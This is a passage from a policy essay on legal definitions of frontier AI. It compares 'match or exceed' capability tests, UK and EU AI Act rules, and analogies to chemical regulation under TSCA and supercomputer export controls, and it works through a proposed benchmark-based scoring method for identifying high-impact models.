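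This is probably an accident of drafting. If a model only had to equal the year-old models, B and C would both stay until E's anniversary in June 2027. The difference matters little for a membership rule, since the Forum can use its judgment about a company that has tied with a competitor, but it would matter more to a company facing a fine.

The delay has two advantages. First, developers know the standard in advance. Anyone who looked at B's scores in September 2025 knew that a new model would need to score more than 70 a year later. Second, the models in the comparison set have been in public use for a year, so outsiders have had time to test them. Under "match or exceed", a developer might have to compare its model with one that a competitor released last week and rely on the competitor's own figures.

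The rule covers more models when progress is fast, because even a mediocre new model may then beat the best model of a year ago. If progress stopped after June 2026, a new model would have to score more than 75 from June 2027 onwards, and E might be the only frontier model left. That seems reasonable if the aim is to gather the companies that are advancing the technology. It suits a law about danger less well, since a halt in progress would not make a new model with a score of 75 any safer.

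### When no model is best at everything

Real models score differently in different subjects. Suppose one of the two best existing models scores 80 in programming and 50 in biology, and the other scores 60 and 75. A new specialist model scores 81 in programming and 20 in biology, and a new all-rounder scores 78 and 74. Whether either new model exceeds the existing ones depends on what "exceed" means.

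| Meaning of "exceed" | Specialist (81, 20) | All-rounder (78, 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the best existing score in both fields | No | No |
| Beats the best existing score in at least one field | Yes | No |
| Has a higher average than any existing model | No | Yes |
| No existing model is at least as good in both fields | Yes | Yes |

The all-rounder is arguably the most impressive of the four models, but it holds no record in either field. The White House phrase "overall more powerful" suggests an average, which would include the all-rounder, but someone has to choose the weights. The all-rounder beats both older models as long as programming counts for between about 5% and 92% of the total, so the choice hardly affects that result. It does affect how the older models compare with each other, because the programmer's favourite beats the biologist's only if programming counts for more than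 about 56%.

The last meaning in the table doesn't require weighting the fields, but it admits far more models as fields are added. If ten models ranked independently in each field, on average about three would have no single rival that beat them in both of two fields, and about five would have none that beat them in all of three. The true numbers would be lower because real rankings are far from independent. The British paper observes that skill at predicting the next word, which is what language models mostly learn in training, correlates strongly with performance on many other tasks. Even so, a test across dozens of benchmarks would admit many models that nobody considers leading.

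The Forum's later rule relies on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The "or" appears to let a model qualify on either kind of test, so a model that is unremarkable at ordinary tasks could qualify by outperforming the year-old models on, for example, an assessment of help with biological weapons. This is sensible for a body concerned with safety, but the Forum doesn't say which assessments count or on how many of them a model must do better.

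The texts also differ on whether to include models that do only one thing. The British paper left out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, the Go program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL-E 3, because none of them can perform a wide enough variety of tasks. The Bletchley Declaration included "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. A narrow model cannot match a general one in every field, so this addition only makes sense if models are compared field by field. The White House commitments covered at least one kind of narrow model, since they set DALL-E 2 as the standard for image generation, although CNAS thought they would probably not apply to narrow systems.

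A model's scores can also change after release, contrary to the assumption in the example. The British paper lists several causes. Asking a model to think step by step improves its answers to mathematical problems. Tools such as a web browser give it new abilities, and a scaffold, software that organises its work on a long task, can help it detect its own mistakes. Further training on a small set of good data can make it much better in one field. All of these methods cost little compared with the original training, and people other than the developer can use them.

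If an outside programmer writes a scaffold in May 2026 that raises D's score from 68 to 71, D beats B and C and becomes a frontier model under "match or exceed", a month after its release and without any action by its developer. But the same scaffold might also raise the scores of B and C. A fair comparison would have to give every model the best available tools or give tools to none, and the 2023 texts specify neither.

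### Models that the public cannot use

The Forum's founding definition refers to "existing" models, which would include a finished model that a company has not released. The White House examples mention only released models, and the Forum's later rule mentions only widely deployed ones. The difference began to matter in practice in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted its latest model to selected organisations.

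Suppose the restricted model scores 80, the best public model scores 70, and a rival is about to release a model that scores 75. If the restricted model belongs in the comparison set, the rival's model is not frontier, and a promise to test frontier models would not apply to it. But the rival would be giving the public abilities it has never had. Worse, a company could exempt its own products by training a model that scores 80, keeping it internal, and then releasing one that scores 75 as an ordinary model.

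Secrecy is another reason to leave private models out, because the rival may not even know that the restricted model exists.

The rival's model will do less damage, however, if selected organisations have already spent months repairing the flaws that the restricted model found. That might justify lighter duties for the rival, but it is a weak case for exempting the rival altogether, because many organisations will not have made the repairs, and software repairs do not protect against other dangers, such as misuse in biology.

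Under the White House definition, a private model can be a frontier model, whether or not it should set the standard for others. It qualifies if it beats every released model. The definition had to cover unreleased models because the companies were promising to test models before release. A model can therefore qualify while only the developer's staff are using it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on such internal use among ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

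A model with a few dozen selected customers is hard to classify as either released or unreleased. "Widely deployed" works better here, because access for selected organisations is presumably not wide, and the twelve months would start only when the model went on general sale. But a model can be on general sale in one country and unavailable in another. Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. A national law that compares new models with "released" ones would need to specify where those models must have been released.

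### Britain has not put its definition into law

The United Kingdom wrote the best-known "match or exceed" definition, but it has no law on frontier AI that could use it. The summit paper was never meant as a statute, and it carried a notice that it did not represent government policy. The Commons committee said in November 2026 that the country had no such law and that its AI Security Institute, which tests new models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee wants legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. The first gap it lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

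The government does not want a dedicated law. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, a British "match or exceed" test would apply mainly to foreign firms, which could choose not to sell in Britain.

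The UK's closest thing to a frontier AI law is part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider using the bill to protect against AI risks, including through ways to report serious incidents and near misses. Ministers then tabled a clause that, by Smith's account, would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith, a critic of the clause, objects that Parliament had little time to examine it. The bill was not yet law at the end of November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Lords would take it up again on 7 December.

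As Smith describes it, the clause depends on who uses a model, not on how the model compares with the best existing ones. A developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relies on its model. A fairly weak model that helps to run a power station might therefore fall under the law.

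## Earlier laws on new chemicals and supercomputers

The American government regulated categories that change with technology long before anyone spoke of frontier AI. The LawAI paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares frontier AI with two of them. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires a review of new chemicals, and a chemical stops being new when the government adds it to a list. Export controls on supercomputers used a speed threshold, which successive presidents raised from 195 million to 190 billion operations a second in about eight years because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

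### How a chemical stops being new

In the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to evaluate industrial and commercial chemicals for "unreasonable risks" (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). The EPA keeps an inventory of the chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and a chemical is new if it is missing from that inventory, regardless of how inventive or dangerous it is. Some entries are confidential to protect trade secrets, but a company that seriously intends to make a substance can ask the EPA whether it is listed.

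Suppose a company invents a solvent for cleaning circuit boards and finds that it is not on the inventory. At least 90 days before making it for sale, the company must send the EPA a notice with the solvent's structure, planned uses, expected volume and any test results it already has. The Act doesn't require a standard set of tests first, so the EPA relies partly on predictive models and on what it knows about categories of similar chemicals.

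Under the 1976 law, the company could go ahead if the 90 days passed without EPA action. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA has had to reach a finding on every new chemical, and the company must wait for it. If the EPA finds the solvent "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", production can start. If the risk may be unreasonable, or there is too little information to judge, the EPA must issue an order, which might require tests or limit how much solvent gets into rivers. LawAI's paper describes this process as a licence. The relevant section of the Act is still headed "Manufacturing and processing notices" in the Environmental Defense Fund's marked-up copy, *Toxic Substances Control Act* (2016), but there has been little difference between a notice and a licence since the 2016 amendments.

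The EPA adds the solvent to the inventory after the company reports that it has started production. Other companies can then make the solvent without filing their own notices, unless the EPA has issued a special rule for it.

A chemical therefore gets onto the list because somebody makes it, not necessarily because regulators understand it. This gap was largest at the beginning, when more than 62,000 chemicals already in commerce were "grandfathered" in, as Bergeson and Engler (2026) put it in *TSCA Chemical Safety*. The original Act never required the EPA to go back and assess them, so LawAI's description of the inventory as a list of chemicals "familiar to regulators" overstates how well regulators knew them. A similar list of AI models that opened in May 2026 with everything then on the market would have classed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as known on its first day.

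### Models that regulators do not yet understand

Under LawAI's "epistemic" test, a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it, even if it was still the best model. A dangerous model could leave too, because regulators would know its dangers. Other rules would have to deal with those dangers, just as TSCA has separate provisions for chemicals already on the inventory.

LawAI sees two advantages in this test. A regulator could handle "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought to look for, separately from risks that it can already measure and reduce. And models could enter or leave the category as knowledge grew, without anyone having to amend a numerical threshold. The test would also avoid the ranking problems of the 2023 definitions, since two models with equal scores could both be frontier models, whichever came first. It might encourage openness too,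 because a developer that let outsiders study its model early could expect the model to leave the category sooner.

Such a test is hard to run. LawAI thinks a legislature would probably have to choose between using a proxy for unknown abilities and having a regulator classify models by a set procedure.

Training compute could be a proxy for familiarity, since a threshold set above the largest run to date would cover only models larger than any that people have studied. The Frontier Model Forum's later rule, which uses twelve months of wide deployment, could also serve as a rough measure. But a year of ordinary use teaches regulators much more about how a model handles everyday tasks such as writing emails than about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

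A regulator would have to keep the list of models. The number of new entries would be manageable, since the EPA handles hundreds of notices about new chemicals a year and Kumar and Manning expect only about 15 new models a year near the frontier. But each model would take far more work than a chemical such as a solvent. The regulator could also keep some entries confidential, as the EPA does, which would help with models that companies keep private.

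The legislature would still have to decide what happens when the regulator can't review a model in time. An understaffed office would let models through unexamined under the 1976 approach and delay them under the 2016 approach, which Congress eventually preferred for chemicals. Delay is a bigger problem for AI, because a model may be out of date within a year, while a solvent may sell for decades.

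*Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites the Federal Select Agent Program, under which officials list biological agents that threaten public health and inspect the laboratories that use them. Unlike the list for chemicals, where a substance faces review because it is missing, this list determines which agents are controlled. The approach suits dangers already identified, but it would miss a model that nobody had examined. The paper also warns that the inspections are often slow and often not independent.

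### What counts as understood

Fifty years after Congress passed TSCA, people still disagree about how much the EPA needs to know. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told a Senate committee on behalf of an industry coalition that the Act does not clearly distinguish a chemical that "may" present an unreasonable risk from one that is "not likely" to. It is also unclear how certain the EPA must be to make the milder finding. Industry has an interest in a low standard of proof, but the ambiguity is real, and how the EPA resolves it determines whether a product reaches the market freely or under restrictions.

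The same argument would be worse for AI. The EPA reviews a chemical under the circumstances of use that are "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen", which are fairly few for a circuit-board solvent. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Chemists can also often predict how a new molecule will behave, because molecules with similar structures tend to have similar effects. But two AI models with the same architecture and number of parameters can behave very differently, depending on their training.

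A molecule also stays the same after it joins the inventory, but developers keep updating their models. If every update counted as a new model, the regulator would never finish its reviews, and if no update did, a developer could completely change a listed model without a new review. Van Arsdale and Frazier mention generic drugs, which get a lighter review if the manufacturer shows they are similar enough to an approved drug. An AI regulator could do the same for a lightly retrained version of a listed model. A pharmacist can check that two pills contain the same active ingredient in the same dose, but similarity between models is harder to measure, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusal to help with something dangerous.

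TSCA also offers a partial answer to the problem of outsiders connecting a model to new tools. The EPA can require, by rule, a fresh notice before anyone puts a listed chemical to a significant new use, such as spraying the solvent in homes. An AI law could require a fresh notice before a company lets a listed model run a laboratory's equipment unsupervised. This would work for companies, but much less well for the thousands of programmers who might try the same thing on their own computers.

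The timing of the review also differs. TSCA exempts small quantities of a chemical made only for research from review, on the assumption that most exposure comes with commercial production. An AI model can do harm while only its developer's staff are using it, so an AI law that copied this exemption would not cover some of the cases that worry people most.

The proposal still seems worth having for the limited purpose of deciding which models deserve close study. It is a poor basis for fines unless the statute specifies what evidence is enough. Whether a model meets the criterion "Regulators are not yet familiar with it" depends as much on the regulators as on the model, so a developer cannot find out by examining its own product.

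### Supercomputer limits from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

Export controls on supercomputers took the opposite approach and used a number that any manufacturer could calculate. The United States wanted to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes, so the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), an official rule, the speed was calculated by taking the rate at which each processor could do arithmetic, adjusting it for the length of the numbers it handled, and combining the results for all the processors. The figure was theoretical because it came from the machine's design and didn't require running a program.

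The limits in the table come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The reasons for them come from official rules and from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The 1992 and 1994 figures defined a supercomputer. The later ones are the maximum performance of computers that companies could export without a licence to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

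| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | The few existing supercomputers ran at speeds in the low hundreds |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Agreement with Japan, the other main producer; the US wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | A study expected computers of up to 7,000 to be on sale everywhere by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military (from January 2000) | Computers at the old limits had become too common to control |
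| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Industry forecasts of mass-market processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Eight-processor computers of about 26,000 were due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left, but a 1998 act required controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Industry expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors |

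By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, roughly thirty to sixty times the supercomputer threshold of 1992. Without later increases in that threshold, an office in Moscow would have needed an American export licence to replace its PCs.

The government had little evidence for the particular levels it chose. The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study gave no empirical support for its claim that computers this powerful could not be controlled, and that officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. The 1996 rules also left exporters to judge whether a customer was civilian or military. The number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons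 laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

Congress responded with the 1998 act, which made the President justify each increase in a report covering whether other countries could supply similar computers, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect on national security. But the reports mostly dealt with the market. The report for August 2000 discussed 22 military uses, although an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

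GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found the case for the last increase just as weak. The President's report named ten companies that would be producing 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002, but by May only Unisys was. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the level on the market and on what it thought it could control. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs.

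By then the limit was serving a different purpose from its original one. According to GAO, the National Nuclear Security Administration concluded in 2001 that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers of nuclear weapons. A limit based on danger might have stayed near that figure, since designing a weapon does not get harder when desktop computers get faster. But the limit was now based on which computers could be controlled, and it had to rise because there is little point in refusing to sell a machine that the customer can buy elsewhere.

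Legislators face the same choice with AI, but they have less reason to raise an AI threshold merely because many models now exceed it. An export ban achieves nothing once rivals sell the same product, whereas a duty to test a model or report accidents can still do some good when other companies have equally capable models.

### Clusters and the failure of the measure

Raising the limit could not fix a more basic problem. The controls applied to individual computers, so a buyer could legally import many small ones and link them into a cluster, with each machine working on part of a calculation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters made from readily available components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. It included a photograph of such a cluster at a research centre in India. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had warned that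 ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

MTOPS was also a bad measure of a single computer's performance. It depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and left out the time taken to fetch data from memory and move it between components. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen.

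The evidence is less clear on how far clusters defeated the controls. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match purpose-built machines, while the State Department maintained that clustering had made control impossible. In 2002 GAO objected that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. The controls had probably become only an inconvenience to determined buyers, which still had some value, but much less than the law was meant to provide.

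Replacing the measure took years. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that dropping MTOPS would require a change in the statute. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, approved a new formula, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules the following April. For a computer with one kind of processor, the new measure is

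APP = W × R

where APP stands for adjusted peak performance, R is the top speed in trillions of operations a second on numbers at least 64 bits long, and W is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The new limit was 0.75. A vector supercomputer therefore needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a cluster of ordinary processors only above 2.5 trillion.

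The government had effectively stopped trying to control ordinary clusters below that level, some of which China had already built. It concentrated instead on the specialised machines that it thought it could still control. This was sensible, although GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report had again not fully met the requirements of the 1998 act. The government later raised the new limit too, including after reports to Congress in 2011 and 2016.

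### How far the supercomputer comparison goes

Clustering would not defeat a training-compute threshold in the same way. MTOPS measured the speed of one machine, whereas training compute includes every operation in the run, wherever it takes place. A run of 2×10^26 FLOP therefore counts in full even if the developer spreads it over a hundred thousand chips.

Training compute can fail as a proxy in the same way MTOPS did. MTOPS largely ignored the links between machines, which became a source of computing power, and training compute also misses some sources of AI capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules based on the scale of initial training are in trouble because companies increasingly improve their models through "reasoning" at the time of use. A model given an hour may solve a problem that it would fail in a minute, and the extra operations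 do not count towards its training total. Someone could also run a thousand copies of a model below the threshold on one task, which is probably the closest AI equivalent to a cluster. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, agree with the California report that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, partly because better training methods also weaken the proxy.

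Even the choice of which operations to count can go out of date. The 2006 formula counts arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which suits scientific simulation, but developers mostly train AI models with much shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip is more than ten times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, so the formula would badly understate its value for AI.

A threshold for frontier AI would also have to rise faster than the supercomputer limit, which rose by a factor of about 2.4 a year on average. Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that kept up with it would rise a thousandfold in about five years. The Commerce Department could change the supercomputer limit quickly once a president had decided to. Its 1994 rule took effect on the day of publication, without the usual public comment period, because it involved a military or foreign affairs function.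 A domestic safety rule would not normally qualify for that exemption, and Van Arsdale and Frazier cite agency estimates that an ordinary rule takes between six months and more than four years to issue.

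## The European Union's test of high-impact capabilities

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. It would do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months (either can extend this to six). By the summer of 2026 the Commission had not done so, and the threshold was still the 10^25 FLOP that legislators had agreed on in 2023. The threshold stands in for a comparison with the best existing models, which have improved greatly since 2023.

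### How a model enters the category

The Act starts from the general-purpose AI model, which is roughly a foundation model. Under the working test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if it used more than 10^23 FLOP in training and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even with ten times that compute, because its range is too narrow. Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, must document them and have a copyright policy.

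Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a smaller class, have heavier duties. They must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to" high-impact capabilities and could affect the EU on a large scale, for example by harming public health or security. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models.

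This resembles the British definition of 2023, but the guidelines clear up one ambiguity. They equate having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst" the most advanced models, so a model can qualify without matching the single best one. They don't specify how large this leading group is. The word "recorded" is also new, and it suggests that only measured results count. In that case, a private model with no published scores might not raise the standard for others, but the Act does not specify whose records to use.

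The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter the class. A model qualifies if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make this decision, called a designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

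Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider before designating a model. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, mentions the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex presumes a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A fairly ordinary model could therefore qualify because it is popular, but Article 3(65) requires the risks to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and it is hard to see how an ordinary model's risks would be.

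The compute threshold is part of the capability route. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The recital calls this an "initial threshold" and describes compute as one of several rough measures of capability.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP isn't presumed to lack high-impact capabilities, so one that used 8×10^24 FLOP and equals the best models is still in the class. But its provider may never have to notify the Commission. Article 52 requires notification of every model with high-impact capabilities, whereas the guidelines say that, until the Commission adopts other criteria, only crossing 10^25 FLOP or heavily modifying a model already in the class triggers the duty. The Commission would have to find the model itself and designate it. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read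 the Article more strictly.

### How a company can contest the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is 2.3×10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then, possibly months before there is a model to test.

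With the notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure, and the guidelines describe two arguments. The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, using benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. Or it can concede that the model has these capabilities but argue that they present no systemic risk. The second argument seems nearly hopeless, because the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is still treated as having systemic risk, and the refusals only help the provider meet its duties.

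The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond.

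If a small company trains a model with 1.5×10^25 FLOP in late 2026 and the model scores far below the leaders on every major benchmark, the company has a good case that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission has said that it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, and that it does not take "most advanced" to mean a fixed level of capability. The company still has to prepare for the heavier duties while it argues its case, and preparing may cost more than arguing.

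### A definition that moves and a number that does not

Suppose a company notified the Commission of a model in September 2025, when the model was among the best in the world, and by December 2026 thirty others have overtaken it. Under Article 3(64) it no longer has high-impact capabilities, but it is still presumed to have them because its training compute hasn't changed.

The Act provides no clear way for this model to lose its classification. A company presents its arguments against classification "with its notification", and the guidelines call for comparing the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". Article 52 lets a provider request a reassessment every six months only if the Commission designated the model using the Annex XIII criteria. The Act has no equivalent procedure for a model classified because it crossed the compute threshold. Its provider could still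 argue that the model no longer meets the definition, and the Commission might agree, but the provider would have to rely on the Commission's goodwill or go to court.

The timing also oddly favours late notification for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that first notifies the Commission in 2027 can presumably compare its model with the leading models of that year, and will find it much easier to show that the model is behind than if it had notified promptly in 2025.

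The legislators' remedy was to require the Commission to keep the threshold up to date. Article 51(3) says that it "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission largely decides when the need has arisen. If it raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, every model between the two values would lose the presumption at once, including any that had become leaders through better methods. The Commission would then have to identify those models by their capabilities or designate them.

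In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for its *Safety & Security Chapter* said in a statement that they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that "only about 5-15 providers" would have the systemic-risk duties. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They accepted that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

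They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, to give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and to explore thresholds based on something other than compute, such as capabilities. They also asked it to announce enforcement priorities that limited the duties to risks specific to the frontier. This last request is the easiest to meet because it needs no delegated act, but a company with an old model would still be subject to the law and would have to rely on the regulator not to enforce it.

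The Act regulates risks specific to the most advanced models, and its code of practice was written for a handful of companies that can afford extensive testing. If the threshold stayed fixed until it covered a hundred developers, applying the same rules to all of them would be hard to justify under the Act's own approach. The arguments for keeping it fixed are that companies can plan around it and that a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2025 doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

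### A scoring method from the Joint Research Centre

If compute is only a stand-in for capability, the Commission needs another way to tell whether a model matches the most advanced ones. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned a proposal from three outside experts. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmark results into one score and compares it with a reference model's score. The study presents the experts' own views, and the Commission has not adopted the method.

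They suggest six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with ten possible answers each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval asks for short computer programs.
- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair faults in real software. The study uses 50 of its 500 tasks to save money.
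- MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering, again in a reduced version.

The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks, on 33 models available in early 2025. The authors combine the results using principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method for summarising many measurements in a few. On a chart with each model's MMLU-Pro score on one axis and its GPQA-diamond score on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the other. PCA finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line summarises both scores. The calculation is the same with four benchmarks.

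Before running the analysis, the authors subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and divide by a measure of how widely the scores vary. Otherwise a benchmark with widely scattered scores would dominate the result. The line that PCA finds, called the first principal component, accounts for 69% of the variation among the 33 models. The next two components account for 18% and 6%. The authors take the first component to represent general capability and use it to give each benchmark a weight. To score a model, they multiply each result (as a fraction between 0 and 1) by the benchmark's weight, add up the products and subtract 5.25. The calculation for GPT-4o is as follows.

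| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The products add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's score is about 0.98 (the authors get 0.99 with unrounded weights). A percentage point on GPQA-diamond counts about 1.65 times as much as one on HumanEval, mainly because GPQA-diamond scores varied less from model to model. Once the authors adjust for that, the four tests contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each. They therefore also offer a simpler version that averages the results, and think it would lose very little.

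The threshold is the score of a reference model, and the authors used GPT-4o as an example. Eight models scored higher. The table lists these eight and some of the models that scored lower, with benchmark results in per cent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79 | 66 | 95 | 97 | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81 | 72 | 73 | 95 | 2.79 |
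| o1-mini | 74 | 60 | 88 | 94 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76 | 61 | 72 | 86 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76 | 55 | 66 | 88 | 1.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 56 | 57 | 94 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68 | 54 | 61 | 82 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71 | 45 | 60 | 82 | 1.11 |
| **GPT-4o (threshold)** | 74 | 44 | 48 | 90 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 70 | 42 | 56 | 87 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73 | 36 | 45 | 83 | 0.52 |
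| Claude 3 Opus | 69 | 44 | 38 | 81 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 7 | 27 | 23 | −2.66 |

The choice of reference model affects the result far more than the statistics do. The authors call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. With o1-preview as the reference, only o1-preview and o3-mini would remain in the category. PCA ranks the models but doesn't determine how many of them belong to the "most advanced" group, and the authors leave that decision to the regulator.

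Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, would have reached GPT-4o's score with about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond, or three more correct answers out of 198. Chance alone could account for that difference, so a regulator would probably need to look at other evidence when a model scored close to the threshold.

### What the scoring method can get wrong

DeepSeek-R1's place near the bottom of the table is a mistake. It was one of the strongest openly available models of early 2025, but in these tests it repeatedly reached the limit on output length before giving an answer. Other entries look wrong too. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has 73% on MATH level 5, slightly more than o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing values statistically, which may explain this score. They present the table as a proof of concept with "many known failures" and say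 that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. R1's result is still a useful warning that a regulator that ran a standard test carelessly could exempt one of the world's best models from its duties.

The authors tested how much the ranking depends on their choices, using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Leaving out any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93. A value of 0.91 means that about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Leaving out two benchmarks gave 0.80 to 0.88, and leaving out ten of the models changed almost nothing. The authors conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but for a law, only swaps across the threshold matter, and the tests don't count those separately.

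They also acknowledge that it is not fully clear what the principal component represents, and that the result depends on which models and benchmarks are analysed. They did not set out to assess whether the method is a suitable legal tool for classifying models. They want any policy that uses it to be flexible enough to switch to a better method.

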